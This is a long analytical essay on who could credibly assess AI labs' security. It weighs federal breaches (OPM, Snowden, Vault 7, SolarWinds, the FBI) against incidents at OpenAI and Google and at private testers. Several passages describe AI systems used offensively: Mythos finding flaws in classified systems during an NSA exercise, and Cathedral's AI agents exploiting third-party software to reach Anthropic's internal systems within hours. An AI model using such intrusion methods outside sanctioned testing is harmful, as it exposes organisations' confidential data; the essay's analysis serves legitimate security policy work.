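On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He said General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him this, and he used it to argue that the government should be required to test powerful models before their release. *The Economist* quoted the remark a few days later in a briefing on the administration's treatment of Anthropic. Social media users then turned it into a claim that AI had hacked the NSA.

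Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defence editor, who wrote the article, tried to correct this. "It would be a mistake to read that literally," he wrote, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and admitted that he should have added caveats. He later posted that an American official had told him Warner had misunderstood Rudd, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports.

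Officials gave reporters a more modest account. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reports that one official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. In *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’*, Wright (2026) reports that other officials told the *New York Times* that the model had not exploited the vulnerabilities, and that the test environment was so tightly controlled that a hacker or foreign spy service could hardly reproduce it.

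It is unclear what the model was tested on. *AI Red Teaming*, a blog post by Kiteworks, which sells data security products, describes a replica of the NSA's classified systems, which would fit the officials' references to a controlled environment. But Finley and Defense One refer to government systems and internal networks without mentioning a replica. The difference matters because a copy may lack the guards, alarms and watchful staff that protect the original, or may contain mistakes that the original does not.

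The exercise shows that some of the government's most sensitive systems, or close copies of them, had flaws that its own staff had not yet fixed, but it does not show that an outsider could have got in. Such flaws are unsurprising in any large network, and the NSA did well to look for them. The agency's record after Snowden is a reason to ask how serious the flaws were and how quickly it repaired them, which nobody has said publicly.

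The exercise is also weak evidence of how well the NSA would assess a lab. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that the Associated Press account rests on a single unnamed official, and both the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the AP. Outsiders have almost nothing to check compared with the Huawei board's yearly reports. The NSA had good reason to keep the flaws secret, but it could have briefly stated whether the model had broken into anything.

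The NSA also relied on a tool it did not control. In June the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, and Defense One reported that some of the agency's analysts then lost access to Mythos 5. The official who spoke to Joshi said the red teams lost Mythos as well. An assessor in that position could lose its best tool halfway through testing a lab, or could end up testing the company that supplies the tool.

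Private testers may be able to do similar work. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and business leaders wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", Finley reported. Many signatories regularly used other models, including freely available ones, for security audits. They wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had a reason to play down how unusual Mythos was. If they were right, though, a lab does not need an intelligence agency for this part of an assessment.

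## The security records of AI labs and private testers

Few organisations could assess AI labs if a past breach disqualified them. The labs are the first to assess their own security, and outsiders or employees have gained access to confidential material at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Firms that test or audit other companies have also lost clients' secrets.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The *New York Times*, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The model weights were apparently safe, but the hacker may have learned valuable research ideas.

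OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but the FBI was better placed to check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI, later warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and said it did so for other reasons.

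### The theft of Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding wrote software for the data centres where Google trains its models, which gave him access to the secrets he took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied the files' contents into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. Google monitored certain transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

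On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had pitched to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office door on days when he was in China.

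Google's logs were good enough to reconstruct Ding's theft, something the CIA could not do properly after Vault 7. But nobody seems to have searched Google's logs thoroughly on 8 December, when the company had caught Ding once and accepted his word about the rest. An assessor should therefore ask whether a lab keeps logs and what it does after a first suspicious upload.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than 2,000 stolen pages about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. It does not list any model weights. The files could help a competitor build a data centre for training models, but would not give it a finished model.

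Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

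The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description helped Ding in court, but it reflects badly on Google, which took 19 months to discover the theft. A trained spy in the same job would probably have been harder to catch.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in a conference room for executives. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. He had no permission to use the room. It had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the building had filmed him near it about six times that month. OpenAI then installed a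 camera in the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single charge of intercepting conversations, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026). Prosecutors have pointed to one-way tickets for his wife and son that the Saudi government originally paid for. His lawyer says his wife left because of a visa problem. On 24 November a judge granted him bail of $1 million and said, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now" (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The trial is due to start in January 2027, and prosecutors say their investigation is still open (凤凰网).

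The Jerusalem Post reported that the device recorded for several days, so the loss may include executives' conversations over that period. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors believe he planted the recorder around 28 September. If so, OpenAI found it within about two days, which is very fast compared with how long the agencies took to find their breaches, but someone without permission to use the room had apparently got into it.

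No matter who planted the recorder or why, the case supports the intelligence veterans in RAND's workshop, who worried more about eavesdropping than some of their colleagues from ordinary cybersecurity did. Their soundproofing would not have helped because the recorder was inside the room, so regular searches would have been more useful.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Later in October Anthropic confirmed that a security start-up called Cathedral had got into some of its business systems. Cathedral said its AI agents had needed less than 12 hours. They exploited flaws in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, and reached salary data, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages. This account comes from Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on the *Washington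 Post*.

Anthropic gave a milder account. It said that Cathedral had seen limited information from its IT, sales and personnel systems, but no model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. The exposed material did include some customers' contact and account details, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

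The two companies also disagree about whether the test was legitimate. Anthropic said that Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and had exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral said it had followed the normal standards for security research. Cathedral sells security, so it had an interest in making the result sound dramatic, while Anthropic had an interest in making it sound minor. Cathedral was founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office once led by Elon Musk. Tangermann (2026) emphasises the connection to Musk in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Musk runs a competing lab, which is a reason to check Cathedral's claims carefully but not evidence that he was involved.

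Even by Anthropic's account, a small company got into a leading lab's internal systems in half a day. That is a poor result for those systems, though half a day may understate the effort, since building the agents could have taken months. The result is more reassuring about the model weights if Anthropic is right that the agents never got near them, but Cathedral may not have tried to reach them. Even without the weights, stolen messages and salary records would help a spy service choose an engineer to approach.

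Anthropic also had little control over what happened to the findings, and the *Washington Post* reviewed Cathedral's report. A tester under contract would normally have to keep such a report confidential.

### Weights that leaked from trusted outsiders

None of these four cases is known to have exposed model weights, but weights have leaked through people whom a lab had trusted with a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French lab Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a version of an older Mistral model.

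Meta intended to share LLaMA fairly widely, so that leak is weak evidence of how well it guards the models it keeps private. Both leaks are more relevant to the risk of letting the NSA run a copy of a model on the agency's own systems, where the lab would depend on everyone with access to the file not to leak it.

### Gladstone AI's report and the labs' claims

In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks, published *America's Superintelligence Project*. The company's founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, wrote it after talking to lab employees, data centre specialists and former special forces and intelligence officers. They concluded that neither the labs nor their data centres could withstand a determined Chinese operation. According to *Time*, the report said an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for months.

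*Time* also reported the Harrises' claim that weaknesses at OpenAI had gone unfixed for months after employees raised them on the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated. Outsiders could not check who was right, because the published report left out the details of the attacks. Omitting them was responsible, but readers had to trust the Harrises and their unnamed sources. The general conclusion was still plausible in April 2025. RAND had found the year before that defending against leading states would take measures well beyond ordinary good practice, and the Google theft had shown that a single employee could take secrets for months.

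Some labs have announced improvements since Gladstone did its research. In March 2025 OpenAI said it had hired SpecterOps, a security company, to run simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. In May Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with its Claude Opus 4 model. It described more than 100 controls, including one that requires two people to approve access to the model's weights and another that limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit is a sensible precaution because the weights are so large that copying them slowly would give the lab time to notice a theft.

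Anthropic said its standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or sophisticated insiders. These were the attackers that most worried the Harrises. Gladstone's warning about states was therefore consistent with what Anthropic, one of the most security-conscious labs, said about itself a month later. It is unclear from the 2026 incidents whether the labs have closed this gap, since nobody has shown that a foreign state was behind any of them.

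### The private testers' own breaches

SpecterOps is one of several private companies that look for weaknesses in the labs. HackerOne, which connects companies with freelance hackers, has run Anthropic's bug bounty. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking abilities and advises labs on protecting them. In September 2025 OpenAI said that two public institutes, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, had found security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. But the institutes mostly test models and products, not the labs' own defences.

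Testers usually publish little about their own security. Many security companies offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm describes the company's controls and assesses whether they worked over a given period. Customers normally have to keep the report confidential. The report is useful evidence, but its value, like that of the accreditation of the CIA's development network, depends on what the auditors had to check.

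Large audit firms have been breached too. In September 2017 the *Guardian* revealed that hackers had broken into the email system of Deloitte, one of the world's biggest accounting firms, which also sells cybersecurity advice. They got in through an administrator's account protected only by a password. Deloitte had discovered the breach in March and believed the hackers might have had access since the previous autumn. It told six clients that the hackers had affected their information and said that very few clients were involved. The *Guardian* later reported that the system held emails from about 350 clients, including US government departments. Both figures could be correct, because the six were confirmed victims, while the 350 included every client whose emails the hackers could have reached.

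Deloitte had neglected a basic precaution that its own consultants would have recommended to any client. The mistake was similar to OPM's, but it does not show that Deloitte's advice was bad.

HackerOne's 2022 breach is closer to what an AI lab would fear, because it involved the theft of information about weaknesses that testers had already found. An employee read hackers' confidential reports and sent some of the flaws to the affected companies under another name, hoping to collect rewards for them. The employee had access for less than three months. HackerOne learned of the scheme on 22 June, when a customer complained about a suspicious and threatening message, and cut off the employee's access within a day. It published a detailed account on 1 July without naming the customers or the flaws.

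The HackerOne insider wanted rewards, and so told customers about the flaws. Someone who sold the reports to a spy service would have had no reason to contact the customers. Like the NSA with Snowden, HackerOne trusted an insider with too much access, but it was far more candid afterwards than most of the agencies were.

### Why counting breaches is misleading

The government has had many more known breaches than the labs, but it is also much larger and older, and foreign states have been attacking it for decades. The known cases at the labs involve employees, a start-up and a hacker whom OpenAI believed to be acting alone. The labs may have fewer known breaches only because fewer capable spies have tried, or because nobody has discovered the ones who succeeded.

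Federal agencies and private companies also face different disclosure rules. Agencies must report major incidents to Congress, and their inspectors general regularly report weaknesses to the public. American companies generally must notify people whose personal data has been stolen, and listed companies must tell investors about breaches that could matter to them. A private company that loses research ideas may not have to tell anyone, as OpenAI's silence in 2023 suggests. The NSA's published backlog of 258 recommendations makes it look bad, but the labs publish nothing comparable, so outsiders cannot tell how long theirs would be.

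The public often learns of a breach from someone other than the organisation that suffered it:

| Breach | Time until the organisation noticed | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OPM, second intruder | More than 11 months | OPM's announcement |
| NSA, Snowden | Almost 11 months | Newspapers |
| CIA, Vault 7 | About 11 months | WikiLeaks |
| CISA, chemical plant files | 3 days | News site |
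| Deloitte, email | Probably 4 to 5 months | Newspaper |
| HackerOne, stolen reports | Less than 3 months | HackerOne's announcement |
| OpenAI, internal messages | Not public | Newspaper |
| Google, Ding | 19 months | Criminal charges |
| OpenAI, recording device | About 2 days | Criminal complaint |

The times are more informative than the number of breaches, but both omit thefts that nobody has noticed. An organisation may have a clean record because its monitoring is poor, and one that improves its monitoring may suddenly report more breaches. A lab choosing between an agency and a private firm would get a fairer comparison by having the same red team try to steal a harmless dummy report from each, and timing how long each takes to notice.

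## What the breaches show about the ability to judge others

How the government's breaches happened matters more than how many there were. An agency that lost files to a patient and well-funded foreign service may still be a good judge of security, but one whose staff posted the administrator password on an internal website is a more worrying choice of assessor. The government's record contains both kinds of failure.

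### The breaches compared

The table below compares eight federal breaches. It leaves out two FBI breaches from 2026, one of a jobs portal and one of a crime database. The portal had to be open to the public, and it was unclear when or how hackers got into the database, according to *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach* (Stevenson, 2026). The table also leaves out the NSA's network failure that November, which Matishak attributed to software patches.

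| Whose system | Route in | Time to discovery | Who discovered it | Earlier warning or approval | Abilities it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, personnel files | Contractor's login | More than 11 months | OPM | Inspector general had warned since 2007 | Custody, candour |
| NSA, Snowden's documents | Insider | Almost 11 months | His employer and the press | A background check had cleared him | Custody, judgement, candour |
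| NSA, hacking tools | Unknown | Unknown | The Shadow Brokers announced it | None known | Custody, judgement, candour; attack skill (in the NSA's favour) |
| CIA, Vault 7 | Insider | About 11 months | WikiLeaks announced it | The CIA had accredited the network | Custody, judgement, candour |
| Nine agencies, SolarWinds | Tampered software update | Up to 10 months | FireEye | Officials had long known the sensors' limits | Custody, threat knowledge |
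| CISA, chemical plant files | Flaw in a supplier's device | 3 days | A researcher and a supplier | CISA had authorised the system | Custody, candour |
| FBI, surveillance records | A third party | Not public | FBI | Not public | Custody |
| CIA and ODNI, public-information system | Unclear, reportedly with an AI hacking tool | Not public | CIA and ODNI | Not public | Custody |

In March 2026 the FBI disclosed a breach of a system that held records of calls to and from phones under surveillance. Hackers with suspected links to China had probably obtained the targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The FBI said in a statement quoted by CPO Magazine that it had spotted the activity itself and that the hackers had got in through a third party. The bureau started investigating on 17 February and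 took until 23 March to decide that the breach was a "major incident". By then it had opened a criminal investigation and begun to tighten its security, as Bloomberg reported in *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). A spy service that found the number of its own recruit at an AI lab among these records could warn the recruit without seeing the rest of the case file.

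Intruders can also change records. Stevenson reported that a former FBI official told CNN that hackers in the crime database could threaten the accuracy of the information officers rely on. An intruder in an assessor's files might mark an open weakness at a lab as repaired, and nobody would look at it again. Assessors therefore have to protect their files from tampering as well as theft.

All eight cases are evidence about how well agencies protect the material they hold. Only the leaked hacking tools are strong evidence about attack skill, and they count in the NSA's favour. The breaches therefore give much more reason to worry that an agency might lose a lab's list of weaknesses than to distrust its assessment of the lab.

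The evidence on judgement is mixed. The CIA approved a dangerous network, and the NSA said it had reduced its number of privileged users but lacked the figures to show it. But OPM's inspector general correctly identified the agency's weaknesses years before the breach, and Britain's Huawei board was right to doubt the company's engineering.

### Patterns and exceptions

Hackers got in through a contractor, supplier or other third party in four cases, and insiders took the files in two. One of those insiders, Snowden, worked for a contractor. A lab that asked only about an agency's own staff and networks would overlook the most common route.

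Outsiders revealed five of the eight breaches. OPM found its second intruder itself, but it had needed a tip to find the first. The other exceptions are the two breaches of 2026. Starks wrote that the CIA and ODNI had discovered theirs but did not explain how.

This pattern partly reflects which breaches become public. Snowden, the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks all wanted attention, whereas a foreign spy service would have kept quiet. The table therefore probably overstates the share of leaks relative to ordinary thefts by spies.

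Most attacks by states are never detected, according to Jeffrey Ladish's *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). Ladish worked on security at Anthropic and later ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. His evidence is that most targets on leaked NSA lists do not appear among publicly known attacks. Some of those victims may have noticed the hackers and said nothing, so the lists are stronger evidence that attacks stay secret than that they go undetected.

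In at least four cases, a simple measure would have made the theft harder. OPM did not require its staff to log in with identity cards, the NSA let one person copy files to a USB stick, and the CIA did not monitor its developers. Many agencies let SolarWinds' software contact any server on the internet. CISA may be an exception, since it said it had quickly installed the fix it ordered other agencies to install.

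Official approval made little visible difference, since OPM lacked it for some major systems while the CIA and CISA both had it.

### A Bayesian example

A breach should lower confidence in an agency less if good agencies are often breached too. This follows from *Bayes' rule*, the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence. The rule compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false, and the more these probabilities differ, the more the belief should change.

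Suppose a lab is 70 per cent confident that an agency is competent at protecting secrets. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Leading states attack every major intelligence agency, so assume that even a competent one has an 80 per cent chance of suffering a breach over some period. An incompetent one has a 95 per cent chance. Then:

P(competent, given a breach) = (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.66

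Investigators then discover that the agency's staff shared administrator passwords. Assume they would find this at 5 per cent of competent agencies that had suffered a breach, and at 40 per cent of incompetent ones. The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary agencies:

| | Competent | Incompetent | Share that are competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Those with a breach | 560 | 285 | 66% |
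| Those with a breach and shared passwords | 28 | 114 | 20% |

The breach lowers the lab's confidence by only four points, because a good agency is almost as likely to suffer one as a bad agency is. The passwords lower it to about 20 per cent, because they are eight times as likely at a bad agency as at a good one. Even four breaches with unknown causes, each counted as separate evidence, would lower confidence only from 70 to 54 per cent.

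Investigators' findings about a breach can also raise confidence in an agency. Suppose a competent agency has a 40 per cent chance of finding an intruder without outside help and an incompetent one has a 10 per cent chance. Learning that the agency found the intruder itself would raise the lab's confidence in its competence from 66 to 89 per cent. FireEye's discovery of the hackers in its own network is evidence of this kind.

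The answer also depends on which of the agency's skills is being judged. Shared passwords are much weaker evidence about an agency's skill at attacking systems than about its skill at protecting its own secrets, because good hackers can be careless too. The CIA's developers shared passwords while writing tools that could break into phones. Suppose investigators would find shared passwords at 30 per cent of breached agencies with skilled hackers and 40 per cent of those without. A lab that was 66 per cent confident in an agency's attack skill would still be about 60 per cent confident after learning about the passwords.

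In real cases, nobody knows the true probabilities. Few agencies are equally good or bad throughout, so a lab should judge the particular network that would hold its files. Nobody has publicly established the cause of the Shadow Brokers leak, so the calculation for that case has to stop after the first step.

### Good doctors in poor health

Agencies that protect themselves badly may still be good at assessing others' security, just as a doctor in poor health may still be good at diagnosing other people. Ladish similarly thinks governments have the best attackers but not the best defenders, and points out that hackers have breached both the NSA and the FBI. In his view, most of the best defenders work for technology companies, which pay more and understand AI systems better. He thinks handing the security of AI labs to the government alone would be "a recipe for disaster".

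Ladish nevertheless wants state experts to test the labs. He doubts that a lab could otherwise know whether it had reached level 5 on RAND's scale, because state hackers are much better than the best commercial testers. They can also do things that would be illegal for a private company, such as planting a spy among the lab's staff or tampering with a supplier's software. An American agency testing an American lab might not be allowed to do all of this either, but its staff would at least know how such operations work.

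Ladish's argument is convincing about the ability of an agency's hackers to find a lab's weaknesses, but less convincing about their ability to judge that a lab is secure. A failed attack may only mean that the testers ran out of time. To make that judgment, an assessor also has to understand defence, which Ladish himself thinks companies are better at.

Some organisations, including the CIA and Deloitte, have known what good security requires and neglected it, like a doctor who smokes. An assessor that does this can still give correct advice. The comparison with a doctor works well for attack skill and threat knowledge, but only partly for judgement.

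It is more worrying when an agency examines its own security and gets the answer wrong, as the CIA and the NSA both did. An agency that misses obvious weaknesses in its own security might miss the same weaknesses when it assesses others.

An assessor's poor security can harm a lab, because the assessor keeps a list of the lab's weaknesses. This makes the assessor less like a doctor in poor health, whose illness does not usually harm patients, and more like a brilliant doctor who keeps leaving patients' files on the train. Patients might still want that doctor's diagnosis, but they would want the doctor to write down as little as possible. A separate worry is that an agency might want to exploit the weaknesses it finds at a lab. That worry is about the agency's motives, so it would remain even if the agency had never lost a file.

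One advantage agencies have in keeping secrets is that people who leak classified files can face very long prison sentences. Schulte received 40 years, mostly for the Vault 7 leak, while Ding received less than one year for stealing Google's trade secrets. The threat probably deters some insiders, but it did not deter Schulte, and Snowden was in Hong Kong before anyone started looking for him.

Some supporters of a larger state role pay little attention to custody. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that asking companies to defend themselves against a determined state is bound to fail. Arnold is a political scientist who has written books about government secrecy and about leakers, including Snowden. He wants the riskiest AI models kept in government-audited data centres, and wants the people who work on them to have government clearances.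 He also supports a bill under which the NSA's AI Security Center would write a security guide for labs.

Arnold argues that these measures are not radical, because the United States already protects nuclear facilities and cyberweapons with similar care. Cyberweapons are a poor example, since both the NSA and the CIA lost control of theirs, and his essay does not discuss either loss. His measures may still be good, because an agency can write sound rules that it fails to follow, and a lab's engineers can judge for themselves whether a guide makes sense. A lab has to trust the agency much more if the agency also stores the results of an audit.

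### How strong the attackers were

Intelligence agencies can also say that they face the most capable attackers in the world. Ladish thinks leading states can break into almost any target if they are willing to commit enough resources. In one of his examples, Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter even though the US government had strong reasons to protect them. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and the hackers first broke into some of the less secure ones, then used that access to reach others.

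The Bayesian example depends heavily on this argument. A competent agency's chance of a breach was as high as 80 per cent only because leading states were attacking it. If the attackers were ordinary criminals, the chance might be 30 per cent. If an incompetent agency's chance remained 95 per cent, a breach would then lower the lab's confidence in the agency's competence from 70 to 42 per cent, rather than to 66 per cent.

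The argument excuses only some of the federal breaches. It applies best to SolarWinds, where Russian spies also got past every commercial product. It does not apply well to Snowden and Schulte, individual insiders of the kind a level 3 defence should stop. OPM's hackers probably worked for a leading state, but almost all of OPM's users could log in with only a password, so a much weaker group might have got in the same way. A lab should therefore ask how hard the attackers had to work as well as who they were.

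Private companies have also lost secrets to fairly weak attackers. Ladish describes how Lapsus$, a group of hackers he half-jokingly calls teenagers, got into the chipmaker Nvidia by tricking people. They stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees without using any zero-days. They also broke into Microsoft and Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. A lab that rejected an agency over an easily avoidable breach would have to hold a private tester to the same standard.

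### Secret successes and undetected losses

The public hears about the agencies' failures more often than their successes. If the NSA were reading a Chinese hacking group's messages, it could not say so without prompting the group to change its methods. VandeHei notes that some of the agency's best tools have long been highly classified. The NSA may therefore be much better at understanding and stopping foreign spies than its public record suggests.

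The public record leaves out both secret successes and thefts that nobody has noticed, so nobody can say whether the successes outweigh the losses. The CIA learned of the Vault 7 theft only because WikiLeaks announced it. An agency could show some of its successes to people with clearances, but it cannot show that it has detected every theft.

Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to give an agency the benefit of the doubt, especially when it makes strong claims. In its December statement, quoted by The Straits Times, the NSA said that working with it "ensures that the technology American companies are building stays secure". The agency's public record does not support a claim that strong.

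Undetected losses also make a clean record hard to interpret. In the earlier example, the lab was 70 per cent confident in the agency. A competent agency might notice 90 per cent of its breaches and an incompetent one only 50 per cent. If agencies disclosed every breach they noticed, a disclosure would raise the lab's confidence to 78 per cent, and no disclosure would lower it to 55 per cent, because the agency might have missed a breach. Most of the federal agencies in the table would not get this increase, since outsiders revealed their breaches.

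### Learning from failure

An agency may give better advice after a serious breach because it has learned from its mistakes. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after Snowden's disclosures, said the agency "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats", according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The NSA began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, watched staff for unusual behaviour and carried out independent audits. A lab setting up a similar programme would benefit from talking to people who have run one, including about what went wrong.

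Auditors found in 2016 and again in 2019 that the NSA had been slow to apply these lessons everywhere. Its staff may well have become better advisers before its own storage became safe. A lab could take their advice on insider threats without giving them access to its files.

Agencies also learned slowly from each other. The CIA task force called Vault 7 a "wake-up call", but Snowden's disclosures should already have alerted the agency. Nine years after the OPM breach, CISA still kept old files where hackers could reach them.

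The government may have learned to notice intruders sooner. At first sight, discovery times have fallen from about 11 months at OPM, the NSA and the CIA to three days at CISA in 2024. The FBI's discovery of its own intruder in 2026 is also encouraging, though the bureau has not said how long the hackers had been inside.

This is weak evidence of improvement, partly because CISA needed outsiders to alert it. Recent discovery times are also bound to look short. If a spy broke into an agency in 2025 and went unnoticed for two years, the breach wouldn't be discovered until 2027, so the recent breaches that are already public are mostly those noticed quickly.

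## How the work of judging AI labs could be divided

A lab does not have to get all five abilities from the same organisation. The federal breaches are mostly evidence about how well agencies protect the information they hold, so a lab could let an agency's hackers test its security but refuse to let the agency keep what they find.

### Who should supply each ability

Knowledge about the threat from foreign spies has to come mainly from intelligence agencies, because much of it is secret. It is also the easiest expertise to share safely, since an agency can describe an attacker to a lab without learning anything about the lab's defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already does something like this. Its free Early Warning Service alerts organisations to threats against their networks, using some sources available nowhere else, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led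 Assessments*.

Private red teams are skilled enough to test a lab's defenses against criminals and industrial spies, the attackers at level 3 on RAND's scale. Ladish is probably right that government hackers are much better at testing defenses against leading states. Private testers should still go first, because the NSA's best people would be wasted on weaknesses that a cheaper team would have found.

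People who have defended large networks should judge the labs' security, working with researchers who know which of a lab's secrets matter most. But the labs should not write the standard themselves, since they could choose one they already meet. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked the Senate to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards (ARI 2026). They were writing about the safety of AI models, but the same conflict of interest arises over security.

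A lab is the best place to keep the list of its own security weaknesses. It needs a copy to make repairs, and every copy elsewhere gives thieves another target. Labs have had breaches too, but a spy who has reached a lab's best-protected systems is already close to the model weights and needs the list less.

Fixed disclosure deadlines and outside inspectors are more dependable than any organisation's willingness to be candid about its own failures. OpenAI did not tell the public about its 2023 intrusion, and Microsoft corrected its account of the stolen key only after repeated questions.

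### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is to give an intelligence agency the whole job. Its hackers could use what its spies had learned without outsiders needing security clearances, and they could try methods that would be illegal for a company. Fewer organisations would handle the findings.

The main drawback is that nobody outside the agency could catch its mistakes. Mingyan Liu makes this complaint about Executive Order 14409 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models have crossed it. The Treasury and CISA help to set the threshold under the order, so Liu slightly overstates the director's power, but all three are government bodies working in secret.

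Another problem, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out, is that the agencies have to share their results with developers only "as appropriate". A developer might be able to accept that in a test of a model's hacking ability, but withholding results would defeat the purpose of testing a lab's defences, because the lab cannot repair a weakness that nobody has told it about.

A civilian body such as CISA or CAISI could lead instead, with intelligence agencies providing advice and some of the testers. Congress and the public could question it more easily than they can question the NSA. There are also only about five frontier labs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed framework, suggests that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than one by private assessors, who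 would have to start from scratch.

The same commentary says this might disappoint because the framework would require CAISI to test each model before release but let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to test on time. CISA has had staffing cuts and has already lost control of a system full of other organisations' security assessments. CAISI has mostly tested models and products, so it would have to learn how to judge guards, staff vetting and networks.

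Under the third arrangement, accredited private testers would attack the labs, and a regulator would oversee the testers. This would draw on the private sector, where many of the best defenders work. A lab could replace a firm that did poor work, and if the labs used different firms, a break-in at one firm would not expose every lab.

An evaluator that wants the lab's business next year has a reason to be lenient. A draft bill Anthropic has circulated in Congress would let labs pay their evaluators, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition would prevent a lab from paying extra for a good result, but not from replacing its evaluator with a more lenient one next time. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluator or limiting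 how many years in a row a firm may evaluate the same lab.

The last option is a board of officials and outside experts that reviews each lab. Britain's Huawei board and the American Cyber Safety Review Board both reached harsh verdicts and published evidence to support them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Civilian, defence and intelligence agencies would together set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance, much as supervisors do at major banks and nuclear plants.

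A board has no hackers of its own, so someone else still has to test the lab. It may also be easy to abolish, as the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025 suggests. A board is better suited to defining good defence and judging disputed results than to doing the whole assessment.

Private testers overseen by a regulator are the best starting point, because financial regulators have used this arrangement for more than a decade and have learned to keep most of the dangerous detail out of their own files. The testers would need help from intelligence agencies to assess labs against RAND's upper security levels.

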